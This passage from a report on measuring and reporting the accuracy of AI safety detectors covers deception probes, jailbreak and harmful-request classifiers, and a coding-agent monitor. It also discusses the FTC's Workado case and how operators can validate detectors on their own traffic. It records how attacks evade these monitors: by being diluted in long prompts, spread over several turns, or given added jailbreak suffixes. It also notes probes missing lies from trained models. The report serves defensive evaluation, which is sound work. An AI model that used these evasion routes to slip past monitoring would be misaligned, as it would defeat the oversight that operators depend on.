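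Long prompts worsen the trade-off, discussed earlier, between averaging token scores and taking the highest one. If an attack takes up 20 tokens of 900,000, it makes up about 0.002% of the tokens being averaged. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but not enough to solve the problem. Taking the highest score finds the attack but also flags most ordinary long prompts. The selected probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest, so a single odd token matters less.

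The four probes trained without long prompts performed similarly on short ones. A team that tested only short prompts could easily have deployed a probe that missed nearly all long attacks, or one that blocked most programmers who pasted in a large codebase. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

Other changes had smaller effects. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It also flagged 7% of legitimate questions about cybersecurity, about ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. A security company would therefore see far more false alarms than a typical customer. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe by comparing designs on these same tests, so its figures are probably a little too good.

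The ordinary prompts include real traffic from Google products, with personal information removed, and the test traffic came from a different product than the training traffic. The attacks came from experts and automated generation rather than from live use, and the long prompts were padded artificially. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the paper gives no error rates from live use.

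### What live traffic has shown

The closest comparison between test and use comes from Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, which missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic ones (see the first section). Because there were so few real actions, the exact confidence interval for the first rate is wide, at roughly 8% to 30%, but all of it lies above 5.7%. The synthetic test was larger and more precise, but its result is less relevant to someone worried about real sessions. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the difference doesn't prove that synthetic tests are too easy in general.

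False alarms are much easier to measure in live use than misses. In the month-long background run by Cunningham and colleagues, the FPR was at most about 0.05% even if every alarm was false, as long as harmful requests are rare. No similar bound exists for misses, because a missed attack looks the same in the logs as a harmless conversation.

### Why some results held and others did not

The studies describe two kinds of failure, and the first is much easier to repair. After a model update, the probe still ranked prompts correctly, and a new threshold restored the FPR. With a new kind of lie, the ranking got worse. Bajwa and Poesio's probes had a best pooled AUC close to 0.72. At that AUC, if scores for lies and honest replies are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector has to flag about 20% of honest replies to catch half of the lies. Changing the threshold would not make such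 a detector acceptable to most operators.

Detectors ranked new items most reliably when these had the same form as the training items. AI Liar kept Apollo's method of changing only the context, and the two claims of inability in the Hopkins study resembled each other. Text detectors recognised text from four different language models, probably because the models' default styles are similar, and did worse when a prompt replaced the default style with an author's. Long prompts fit the same pattern, since the attack was unchanged but made up a far smaller part of the input.

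Variety in the training data helped only when the researchers knew what change to prepare for. Kramár and colleagues could anticipate long prompts, and either a different probe design or suitable training data was enough to handle them. Hopkins and colleagues trained on several kinds of lie, hoping this would also cover kinds they had left out, but it didn't. Unlike the lengths, languages and formats that users will send, the ways a future model might deceive can't be listed.

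Larger models are the main reason for optimism about lie detection. Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, and Apollo's probe on a large model did well on Roleplaying. So far, this improvement has been shown only for lies that someone asked for or provoked. The trained models on which the probes failed had 27 billion parameters and were fairly recent, so small size doesn't obviously explain those failures.

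The published cases are not a random sample of deployments, because researchers who study robustness look for changes that break detectors, and sellers have little reason to publish a disappointing result from a customer. The share of failures among them therefore can't be used to estimate the risk of failure. There is also no standard amount to subtract from a published AUC. A single deception probe's AUC fell by 0.03 on one new set of lies and by 0.29 on another.

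## Writing the performance statement

Suppose a company advertises a safety probe with the claim "AUC 0.92, large effect (d = 2.0)". Both figures may be correct, but under the normal model either can be calculated from the other. A buyer can't learn from them what the probe looks for, how often the probe misses it, or how many false alarms to expect.

### From one line to a full statement

The company can supply all this from its own test records. (The test described here is invented.) The, statement starts with the target and the unit of alarm, as in "The probe flags conversations in which a user asks the company's coding assistant for help with a cyberattack." Without the word "conversations", a buyer might read the FPR as a rate per message and multiply it by the number of messages instead of the number of conversations. The statement also gives the assistant's release number, because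 the probe reads that model's activations.

The next part of the statement covers the items and their labels. The negatives are 4,000 harmless conversations drawn at random from July's traffic, and the positives are 400 attacks that contractors wrote. From this, the buyer can see that only the false alarm figures come from real use. Two security specialists labelled every conversation without seeing its score.

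An operating point can now replace the words "large effect". Before the test, the company set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless conversations. In the test, the probe flagged 44 of the 4,000 harmless conversations and caught 148 of the 400 attacks. That gives an FPR of 1.1% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.5%) and a TPR of 37% (32% to 42%).

These averages combine groups with very different rates. The probe caught 120 of 250 attacks that asked for help directly (48%), but only 28 of 150 that spread the request over several turns (19%). It flagged 12 of 200 legitimate questions about security (6%) and 32 of the other 3,800 harmless conversations (0.8%). If such questions make up half of a security firm's harmless traffic, the firm can expect an FPR of 3.4%, the average of the two rates and about three times the overall figure.

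The company also runs a word-frequency classifier as a baseline, which takes almost no compute. It catches 21% of the attacks at the same FPR. The probe is clearly better, but the baseline catches more than half as many attacks as the probe does.

Precision depends on the buyer's base rate, so the company calculates it for two base rates. If one conversation in 100 is an attack, 25% of alarms will be true, and if one in 1,000 is, 3% will be. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* (Loaiza-Bonilla, Leyfman and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. It estimates that a common stool test with specificity fixed at 94% would find 3.3 cancers and about 25 advanced precancerous growths per 1,000 people screened, and would send 81 people for a colonoscopy. The paper puts these estimates in a separate table from measured results. A detector's publisher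 should likewise make clear that its precision figures are calculated, not measured.

Adding the limits of the test, its date and the tester gives a statement of about 160 words:

> Probe 2.1 flags conversations in which a user asks our coding assistant (release 7.2) for help with a cyberattack. We tested it in August 2026 on 4,000 harmless conversations, sampled at random from July traffic, and 400 attacks written by contractors. Two security specialists labelled each conversation without seeing the probe's score. We set the threshold beforehand to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless conversations. At that threshold, the probe caught 37% of attacks (95% interval 32–42%) and flagged 1.1% of harmless conversations (0.8–1.5%). It caught 48% of direct requests but 19% of requests spread over several turns, and it flagged 6% of legitimate security questions. A word-frequency classifier caught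 21% of attacks at the same false positive rate. The probe's AUC was 0.92. We calculate that 25% of alarms will be true if 1 conversation in 100 is an attack, and 3% if 1 in 1,000 is. We have not tested other languages, later releases or attackers who know about the probe. Our own team ran the test, and no outsider has repeated it.

The AUC stays for researchers who compare probes. Cohen's d can move to the full test record, along with histograms of the scores.

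| The user's question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| Does it look for what I want to find? | Target, labels |
| How many false alarms will I get? | FPR and unit of alarm, multiplied by my traffic |
| What will it miss? | TPR with its interval, TPR by kind of attack |
| How many alarms will be worth reading? | Precision at the base rate closest to mine |
| Will the result hold for me? | Source of the items, model version, subgroups, conditions not tested |
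| Would something simpler do? | Baseline |
| How far can I trust the figures? | Threshold rule, date, tester |

The fifth question is the hardest for a publisher to answer, because the statement can only show users where their own data differ from the test. The seller left out that information in the best-documented legal case about a detector's accuracy.

### The Workado case

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a detector of AI-written text to marketers, students and other writers. A limited version was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 the company also sold a subscription for $49 a month. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company claimed on its website that the detector was 98% or 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. The company even advertised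 that the detector would flag human writing that sounded robotic.

The FTC alleges that Workado had neither built nor trained the model behind its product, and had not tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Two students in Norway, Sivesind and Winje, had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Their thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, reports an accuracy of 98.2% for this type of detector on such abstracts, under the heading "in-domain". The students also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. On that text, the FTC says, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

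The 53.2% is a TPR, but the FTC called the rounded 53% an "accuracy rate" in its April 2025 press release and quoted an official who said the product did no better than a coin toss. If the TPR comes from the same test as the 74.5%, and that test had equal numbers of human and AI passages, the share of human passages classified correctly was 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8%. The FPR was then about 4%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the scores for human and AI passages are normally distributed with equal spread, these rates imply an AUC of about 0.90, close to the 0.92 in the claim at the start of this section.

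The complaint limits the coin-toss comparison to users who only want to know whether AI-written marketing copy will be detected. All of their items are positives, so the TPR is the right figure. The press release left out this restriction, and the law firm Crowell & Moring then repeated the 53% as an accuracy rate in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025).

Sivesind and Winje reported a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 96.8% on research abstracts, which implies an FPR of about 3.3% on a balanced test. Moving to non-academic text therefore seems to have cut the detection rate by nearly half while barely changing the FPR. These results don't excuse Workado's 98% claim, which it applied to text that the test had not covered. But a buyer who saw only the 98% figure or only the 53% figure would have misjudged the tool.

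### What the order requires and what it leaves open

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated 21 August 2025, settles the case without Workado admitting or denying the allegations. Workado may make claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content only if the claims are not misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. This means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable.

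Workado must also keep the records behind each claim. They include:

- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing its metrics
- the test data, their sources and the share of each class
- any steps taken to keep training and test data apart
- the reasons why the test data suit the expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including tables of correct and incorrect classifications.

A separate clause requires Workado to also keep results that contradict or qualify a claim. These records would supply most of a performance statement, and the requirement to justify the test data directly addresses the problem in this case.

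However, Workado doesn't have to show the records to its customers. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an official summary for public comment, described a duty to post a statement about the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) doesn't include this duty in either the version proposed that April or the final one, though both refer to a "Public Statement" provision that doesn't exist.

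The order also does not require a minimum number of test items, a maximum error rate, a particular metric or confidence intervals. Crowell & Moring think that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing, but that it will probably require information about how a model was trained and tested.

EPIC (2025), a US privacy organisation, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its algorithms to independent testing, because ordinary consumers cannot check its claims themselves. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for the same, and also wanted Workado to publish the tool's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined both requests, replying that evidence can include independent testing and that the ban on unsupported claims already addresses the alleged conduct.

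The request for publication seems the more important of the two. People outside Workado had already tested the model and put the results online, but Workado quoted the result for the wrong kind of text. If Workado had been required to name the test items beside the 98% figure, any customer who read the claim would have seen the problem. Independent testing matters more when the seller holds all the data, as most makers of probes and monitors do.

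The settlement required no payment, but each future violation could cost up to $53,088. It binds Workado and its successors, normally for 20 years, and covers only products that detect AI-generated or AI-altered content. Makers of guard classifiers have no duties under it, but the general US ban on deceptive advertising still applies to them.

### What existing standards ask for

Medical researchers already have a checklist for studies of this kind, STARD 2015, which covers the accuracy of diagnostic tests. An extension for AI, STARD-AI, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025 (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, 2025). It has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four are revisions of older ones. *AUDIT-AI* applies all 40 to commercial text detectors.

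TRIPOD+AI is a related checklist for studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, whereas STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. STARD-AI is suitable for reporting how many items a detector classifies correctly. TRIPOD+AI becomes useful if the maker also presents the detector's score as a probability, such as "80% likely to be AI-written".

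Three other documents come from computing and standards bodies. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a released model. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, is an international specification for measuring how well machine learning models classify. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* in 2026.

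| Standard | What it asks for | What a detector statement still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| STARD 2015 | How the cases were chosen, thresholds fixed in advance, who was blind to what, the table of outcomes, intervals | Details of the AI system and its training data |
| STARD-AI | Also who labelled the data, the intended user, analysis of errors and fairness, commercial interests, whether outputs are stored for audit | Unit of alarm, cheap baseline, precision at several base rates |
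| TRIPOD+AI | How a prediction model was developed and validated, and how well it performs | An operating point with its alarm load |
| Model cards | Intended use, evaluation data, metrics, results by group, caveats | A threshold rule and the user's base rates |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Consistent ways of calculating and comparing classification measures | The user's setting |
| NIST's 2026 report | A distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and on the wider population of similar questions | Error rates for the detector's own task |

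STARD-AI comes closest to what a detector's user needs. One item covers how the researchers handled indeterminate results, and reporting this would have shown how "Mixed" verdicts were treated in text detection. Another covers whether the test data reflect how common the target is in intended use. Workado's omission falls under an item on how any external test set differs from the training data.

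According to the *OSF Pre-Registration Form*, the study aims to test whether five commercial detectors give higher AI scores to older medical papers from institutions outside the English-speaking countries. The researchers can describe the papers, the thresholds (25%, 50% and 75%) and the people who classified each paper's origin without seeing its scores. But as outsiders, they cannot complete the item on how the detectors were developed, because the vendors don't disclose it.

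A seller who builds on someone else's model should copy the test conditions along with the accuracy figure, because even an accurate model card can fail to protect users if the seller leaves those conditions out. Sivesind and Winje's card gives the training data, the training settings and several measures of accuracy, and labels the results "in-domain", but Workado's customers never saw that label.

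### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires providers to declare in the instructions for use the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must include performance for specific groups of people. The Act does not specify a metric, so a provider could try to comply with an AUC alone, but users could learn little from that about the accuracy to expect at the threshold in use.

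These duties were set to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Most safety detectors probably fall outside the high-risk categories in Annex III, which does not list guard classifiers on general chatbots, probes for deception or monitors of coding agents. It does list systems that detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. A text detector that a university uses to detect cheating in examinations could therefore qualify, but it is less clear whether one that checks essays written at home would. Annex III also covers polygraphs and similar tools for police and migration authorities, so a lie detector for people could be high-risk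 even though one for language models is not. If a detector is one component of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, the duty to declare accuracy applies to the system as a whole.

### Objections to full disclosure

Publishing a threshold could help attackers, but only rarely, because they would need to calculate the probe's score for their own prompts. Users don't need the number either, so the statement above gives only the rule and the resulting error rates. Results by subgroup are a more serious problem. If the statement reports that the probe catches 48% of direct requests and 19% of those spread over several turns, attackers learn that spreading a request over several turns is more likely to evade the probe.

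Keeping a detector's weak points secret protects it less if it blocks requests openly, because attackers can find them by trial and error. They can't do this if the detector silently alerts a reviewer, so the maker then has good reason to withhold the names of the weak groups. The maker can still give those names to customers and an outside tester in confidence, and publish the range, "19% to 48% across two kinds of attack", so that customers have more than the average.

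Test data may also be private, because real conversations contain personal information and real attacks may contain dangerous instructions. The statement needs to give only the data's source, the number of items and how they were labelled. An outside tester can run the detector inside the company's systems, read a sample of the labels and publish the counts without taking any conversations away. This test is worth little unless the tester chooses some of the items and is free to publish a bad result. STARD-AI similarly asks researchers to state what data are available and under which restrictions.

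Experience in medicine supports the objection that people follow checklists only partly. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, checked 51 conference abstracts against a shortened STARD list of 11 items and found that they covered 5.8 items on average. All named a measure of accuracy, but only 8 gave its precision, for instance as a confidence interval, and only 28 gave the number of people with and without the condition. As far as McGenity and colleagues knew, neither conference had asked authors to use the list.

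Enforcement may make performance statements more complete. McGenity and colleagues cite a study of radiology research in which journals that had adopted STARD published more complete reports, though those journals may differ in other ways. A buyer has more power than most journals and can refuse to consider a detector whose maker leaves fields blank. The maker should write "not measured" for any missing result, because readers notice a stated gap more easily than a missing line. Even a partly completed statement would be an improvement on an AUC and a d alone.

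Sellers may worry that they will lose customers if they report performance candidly, because "catches 37% of attacks" sounds worse than a rival's "AUC 0.95", even if the rival's detector catches fewer. One seller can't solve this, but a buyer can by asking every seller for the TPR at the same FPR on the same items.

Finally, few people read long statements. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. The 160-word statement should therefore come first, for anyone choosing a detector, and the full record should go in a separate document for testers and specialists. A statement this short is realistic, since the 11 items of the shortened STARD list fit into an abstract of 200 to 300 words.

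Advertisements and news reports need an even shorter statement, and shortening can introduce errors, as when the FTC's press release called a TPR an accuracy rate. The maker can reduce that risk by writing the short version itself and naming each rate in words: "In our own test in August 2026, the probe caught 37% of cyberattack requests and flagged 1.1% of harmless conversations."

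## Validating a detector on your own data

A seller's figures, even when well reported, only describe how a detector performed on the seller's test items. Users who want to know how it will perform on their own traffic have to test it there. For example, a hypothetical company is considering a detector of harmful requests for its customer-service chatbot, which receives 200,000 messages a month.

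### Fix the decision before the test

The company first decides what an alarm will do. Nine false alarms out of every ten may be acceptable if an alarm sends the message to a reviewer, but that would be far too many if it closes the customer's account. The action also determines whether to count messages or conversations. A company that ends a whole conversation after one flagged message has to label and count conversations, but this one will only review single messages, so it can count messages.

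It then writes down which results would justify adopting the detector:

> We are deciding whether to send flagged messages to our reviewers, who can check 2,500 a month. Each flagged message counts as one alarm. We will set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of messages in April traffic, then measure the results on May traffic. We will adopt the detector if at least 5% of alarms are harmful, it catches at least 40% of harmful messages, and it finds at least twice as many harmful messages as our keyword filter. It must also flag no more than 3% of messages in any customer group that sends 5,000 or more. An estimate passes if its whole 95% interval is above the minimum, and fails if the whole interval is below. If the interval for the share of harmful messages caught includes the minimum, we will label 9,000 more unflagged messages, once, and apply the rule again. If the interval still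 includes the minimum, we will not adopt the detector.

The acceptable FPR is implicit here. Nearly all messages are harmless, so flagging 1% of traffic keeps the FPR at about 1% or lower.

A written rule matters most when a result is nearly good enough. In the monitor study discussed earlier, Gao set a minimum TPR of 80% at both false alarm budgets before analysing any operating point. The combined monitors for high-stakes inputs and for refusals both fell short, although one reached 78% at the larger budget. Someone who saw the 78% first could easily have decided that 75% was enough. Gao doesn't claim that 80% is the right minimum for everyone.

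The company's plan allows one extra batch of labels, of a fixed size. Without that limit, the company could keep labelling until it got a favourable result by chance, then stop.

### Draw a random sample of real traffic

The test messages should be a random sample of what the detector will receive in use, after any earlier filters. Sampling over a full month covers weekends, paydays and other regular changes in what customers ask. Past incidents and customer complaints are easy to collect and useful for finding weaknesses, but they can't be used to estimate how common harm is or how often the detector raises false alarms.

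If the company adds such cases, it has to keep them apart from the random sample. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running conversations with chatbots, does this for messages that need memory of earlier conversations. It has 1,227 messages drawn without regard to whether they need memory, and 373 that the researchers found by searching for ones that do. The researchers use only the first group to calculate every rate that describes the traffic, because a rate for all 1,600 would describe neither the traffic nor the messages they searched.

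Setting the threshold on April and measuring on May also tests whether the threshold holds from one month to the next. But the same message can appear in both months, such as when customers paste in a standard form. In the published split of the refusal benchmark that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set, so Gao repeated the analysis on the other 762. The company can likewise report the May results with and without messages that are copies or close copies of April's.

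### Label without seeing the scores

People who know that a detector flagged a message will probably look harder for something wrong with it, so the company should mix flagged and unflagged messages in random order and hide the scores from the labellers. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) describes a careful version of this for a program that searches for people whose photographs are in both the training and the test data of a face recognition system. Reviewers saw the suspected matches in random order, without their similarity scores or the score ranges they came from. They could mark a match as unjudgeable, which removed it from the calculation. The company should give its labellers this option too and report how often they use it.

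Blinding can make labels less accurate if the detector finds evidence that people miss. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) tested language models that read transcripts of AI agents and look for faults in the benchmark, such as a leaked answer. The people who graded the 742 transcripts in the final test could see the models' output. This probably helped them, since some faults were hard or impossible to find unaided, but it may also have made them agree with the models too readily. A safer procedure is to record a blind label first, then show the reviewer the detector's evidence and record any change. The company can then calculate its results with both sets of labels.

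Labelling harmless messages as harmful can distort the recall estimate much more than overlooking harmful ones. If labellers overlook a fifth of the harmful messages, both flagged and unflagged, the estimate doesn't change, because the numbers caught and missed both shrink by a fifth. But if they label one harmless message in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 3,000 unflagged messages will contain about three that are wrongly counted as misses. With harm this rare, that could equal the number of real misses. A second person should therefore check every message labelled harmful, again without knowing whether the detector flagged it.

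### Set the threshold on your own traffic

A threshold that gives the intended FPR on someone else's harmless items can give several times that rate on a user's own. Tehabsim and colleagues set their jailbreak detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, the MTK detector's FPR stayed close to 5% in the case they checked. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model, which is about two to five times the intended rate.

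The mismatch also makes detection look better than it is. The table shows results for the simple linear probe in the same study.

| Chat model | FPR on real prompts, threshold from Dolly | TPR at that threshold | TPR, threshold from real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

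The TPRs in the third column are high partly because the threshold was too low for real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on real prompts, the FPR on other real prompts was close to or below the 5% target, and the probe's TPR was 20 to 36 percentage points lower.

Most of the high FPRs were above the 9% that an unlucky draw of 200 calibration prompts could produce, so chance doesn't explain them. MTK's FPR was also lower when its threshold was set on equally small sets of ToxicChat prompts, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. MTK and the probe probably had high FPRs partly because their reference data included Dolly prompts, which therefore got unusually low scores.

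On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, the Dolly thresholds exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly. Prompts from another company's users are therefore a better starting point than curated ones, but they don't replace your own.

Our company can set its threshold without labels because so little of its traffic is harmful. It uses the score that 1% of April's messages reach or exceed. If harmful messages made up a large part of the traffic, the company would have to remove them before setting the threshold this way.

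### Estimate recall from two samples

In May, the detector flags 2,000 of the 200,000 messages. If the company labelled 3,500 messages completely at random, it would expect to find only about eight harmful ones, too few to say much about the detector. It learns more by sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately:

| | Messages | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in total |
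|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 60 (12%) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 198,000 | 3,000 | 3 (0.1%) | 198 |

Precision is 12%, with an interval of about 9% to 15%. The detector raised an estimated 1,760 false alarms on 199,562 harmless messages, an FPR of about 0.9%. The estimate of recall is:

recall = 240 / (240 + 198) = 55%

This figure is much less certain than the other two. With three harmful messages found in 3,000, the true share could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.29%, or 41 to 579 missed messages among the 198,000. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 85%, even if the 240 were exact. One more harmful message in the unflagged sample would have lowered the estimate to 48%, and one fewer would have raised it to 65%. If the labellers had found none, the company might have announced a recall of 100%, although by the rule of three the true recall could still have been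 as low as 55%.

Reviewing only flagged messages gives no information about recall. The company would know that the detector caught about 240 harmful messages, but not whether it missed ten or 10,000. Teams that work through a queue of alarms are usually in this position, however many alarms they review.

Pooling the two samples without weighting them is also misleading. The detector flagged 60 of the 63 harmful messages the labellers found and 440 of the 3,437 harmless ones, so its recall appears to be 95% and its FPR 13%. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias, which arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

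*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers, and biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find five. The scan's sensitivity is 91% if we count only the patients who had biopsies, but 57% if we weight each group by its size, as in the calculation above.

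Cronin and Vickers also show that the weighted figure is unreliable when there are few missed cases. They simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUC of 0.75, in which only 10% had the definitive examination. Across 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the corrected AUCs ran from 0.58 to 0.86, and the calculated 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. They also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test in which one missed case would have reduced the corrected sensitivity from the reported 100% to 70%.

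The weighting is still right because it removes a large bias. But the company should report recall with its interval, and narrowing that interval takes many more labels. If the company labelled 12,000 unflagged messages and found harm at the same rate, the interval would shrink to 41–70%.

### Sample more heavily near the threshold

The company can label fewer messages if the ones the detector misses tend to score just below the threshold. Suppose 150 of the 198 missed messages are among the 8,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones. Labelling a random 800 of those 8,000 and a random 2,200 of the other 190,000 would estimate the number missed about as precisely as labelling 7,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages. The company would again weight each group by its size.

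*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) takes this approach with a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. The researchers sampled most heavily where the model's probability was between 0.30 and 0.95, took 100 reports from above that range and 25 from below it, and weighted each report by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Sampling only 25 reports from the lowest scores is risky, because even if none of them had mentioned a pregnancy, as many as 11% of the reports in that range could have. The company's detector would give a wholly unfamiliar kind of attack a low score, so such attacks would be among the 190,000 lowest-scoring messages. If the company skipped those messages, it would be assuming that the detector misses no kind of attack.

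### Correct the labels of an AI judge

At 30 seconds a message, labelling 3,500 messages takes about 29 hours. Many teams use a language model as a judge instead. Its accuracy is usually given as sensitivity (its TPR) and specificity (1 − its FPR). The share of messages it labels harmful, the judged share, is then:

judged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

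true share = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives this derivation and notes that the formula fails if the judge is equally likely to flag harmless and harmful items, because the denominator is then zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model judges, estimating the two rates from items that people have also labelled.

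*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction with GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs taken from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Suppose a judge with these error rates labels the company's two samples:

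| Sample | Truly harmful | Labelled harmful by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 500 flagged messages | 60 (12%) | 66 (13%) |
| 3,000 unflagged messages | 3 (0.1%) | 98 (3.3%) |

Precision hardly changes, but estimated recall falls from 55% to 4%. The judge mislabels only 3% of harmless messages, but nearly all unflagged messages are harmless, so these errors far outnumber the harmful messages the detector missed.

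Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the direction of this bias. A judge overestimates the share of positives whenever the true share is below:

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

For this judge, the limit is 20%. Harmful messages are usually far rarer than that, so uncorrected judges will tend to make a detector appear to miss more harmful messages than it does.

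The correction works well enough on the flagged sample, where it turns 13% back into 12%. On the unflagged sample, it is correct on average but practically useless, because nobody knows the judge's specificity precisely enough. When the true share is close to zero, the formula for the standard error in Lee and colleagues' paper has one term that comes from measuring specificity on m harmless items:

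standard error ≈ √(specificity × (1 − specificity) / m) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 94 items, this is 2.2 percentage points, far larger than the 0.1% share the company is trying to measure. Reducing it to 0.05 points would require people to label about 175,000 harmless messages, far more than the 3,000 the judge was meant to save them from labelling. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, which may be precise enough to measure a chatbot's share of correct answers but not to measure rare harm.

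The judge works better as a first filter. People check the 98 unflagged messages it labels harmful and discard the false positives, which takes less than an hour. The company then divides the remaining count by the judge's sensitivity to account for the harmful messages the judge missed.

This still assumes that the judge detects harm as reliably in unflagged messages as in flagged ones. It may not, because both the detector and the judge could miss a request in coded language. The company would then underestimate the detector's misses and overestimate its recall. To check for this, people have to label some of the unflagged messages that the judge classified as harmless.

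Researchers disagree about how far a judge's error rates carry over from one set of items to another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the mix of positives and negatives changes, provided the judge's errors depend only on the true label. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a large violation of that condition. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. The correction divides by this value, so at 0.09 it multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In one comparison of the two models' accuracy in biology, applying the same correction to both gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

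Fiedler's judges graded exam answers, and another judge might be more consistent on harmful requests, but Tehabsim and colleagues also found automated labels of harm unreliable. They read 40 chatbot replies that counted as harmful on HarmBench, a common safety benchmark, and only three met their stricter standard, which required harmful information that someone could act on. Part of that gap comes from the stricter definition, so the company should also write its own definition of harm into the judge's instructions.

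### When there are no real positives

A company may label thousands of messages and find no harmful ones. It can still measure the FPR, which depends only on harmless messages, and it can estimate an upper limit on how common harmful messages are. If none of 3,000 random messages are harmful, the harmful share is probably below 0.1%, or fewer than 200 messages in a month's traffic. But the company can't estimate recall from real cases.

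The usual substitute is to plant examples, which means writing harmful messages and running them through the detector. The result applies only to messages like the planted ones. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on 850 harmful requests, once as plain requests and once with a jailbreak suffix added at the end:

| Chat model | Caught without the suffix | Caught with the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 93.5% | 11.2% |
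| Llama-3 | 96.9% | 0.7% |
| Mistral | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Vicuna | 6.7% | 1.8% |

A company that tested MTK on Llama-3 by planting only plain requests would have concluded that it catches nearly everything. With a published suffix added to the same requests, MTK would have missed them almost every time.

Planted examples are better at exposing a bad detector than at proving a good one. The company can reject a detector that misses simple requests it was sold to catch, as MTK did on Vicuna, but catching them shows only that the detector handles those requests. Planting several kinds of attack, some written by people outside the team, reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of overlooking a weakness. The examples also need to match real messages in length, spelling and format, or the detector may flag them because of their style.

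Recall on planted examples should have its own line in the results. Mohl and colleagues had few natural examples of the faults they were looking for, so they created artificial ones to develop their scanners. They left the artificial examples out of all the performance figures they reported for the final test.

### Check subgroups and a cheap baseline

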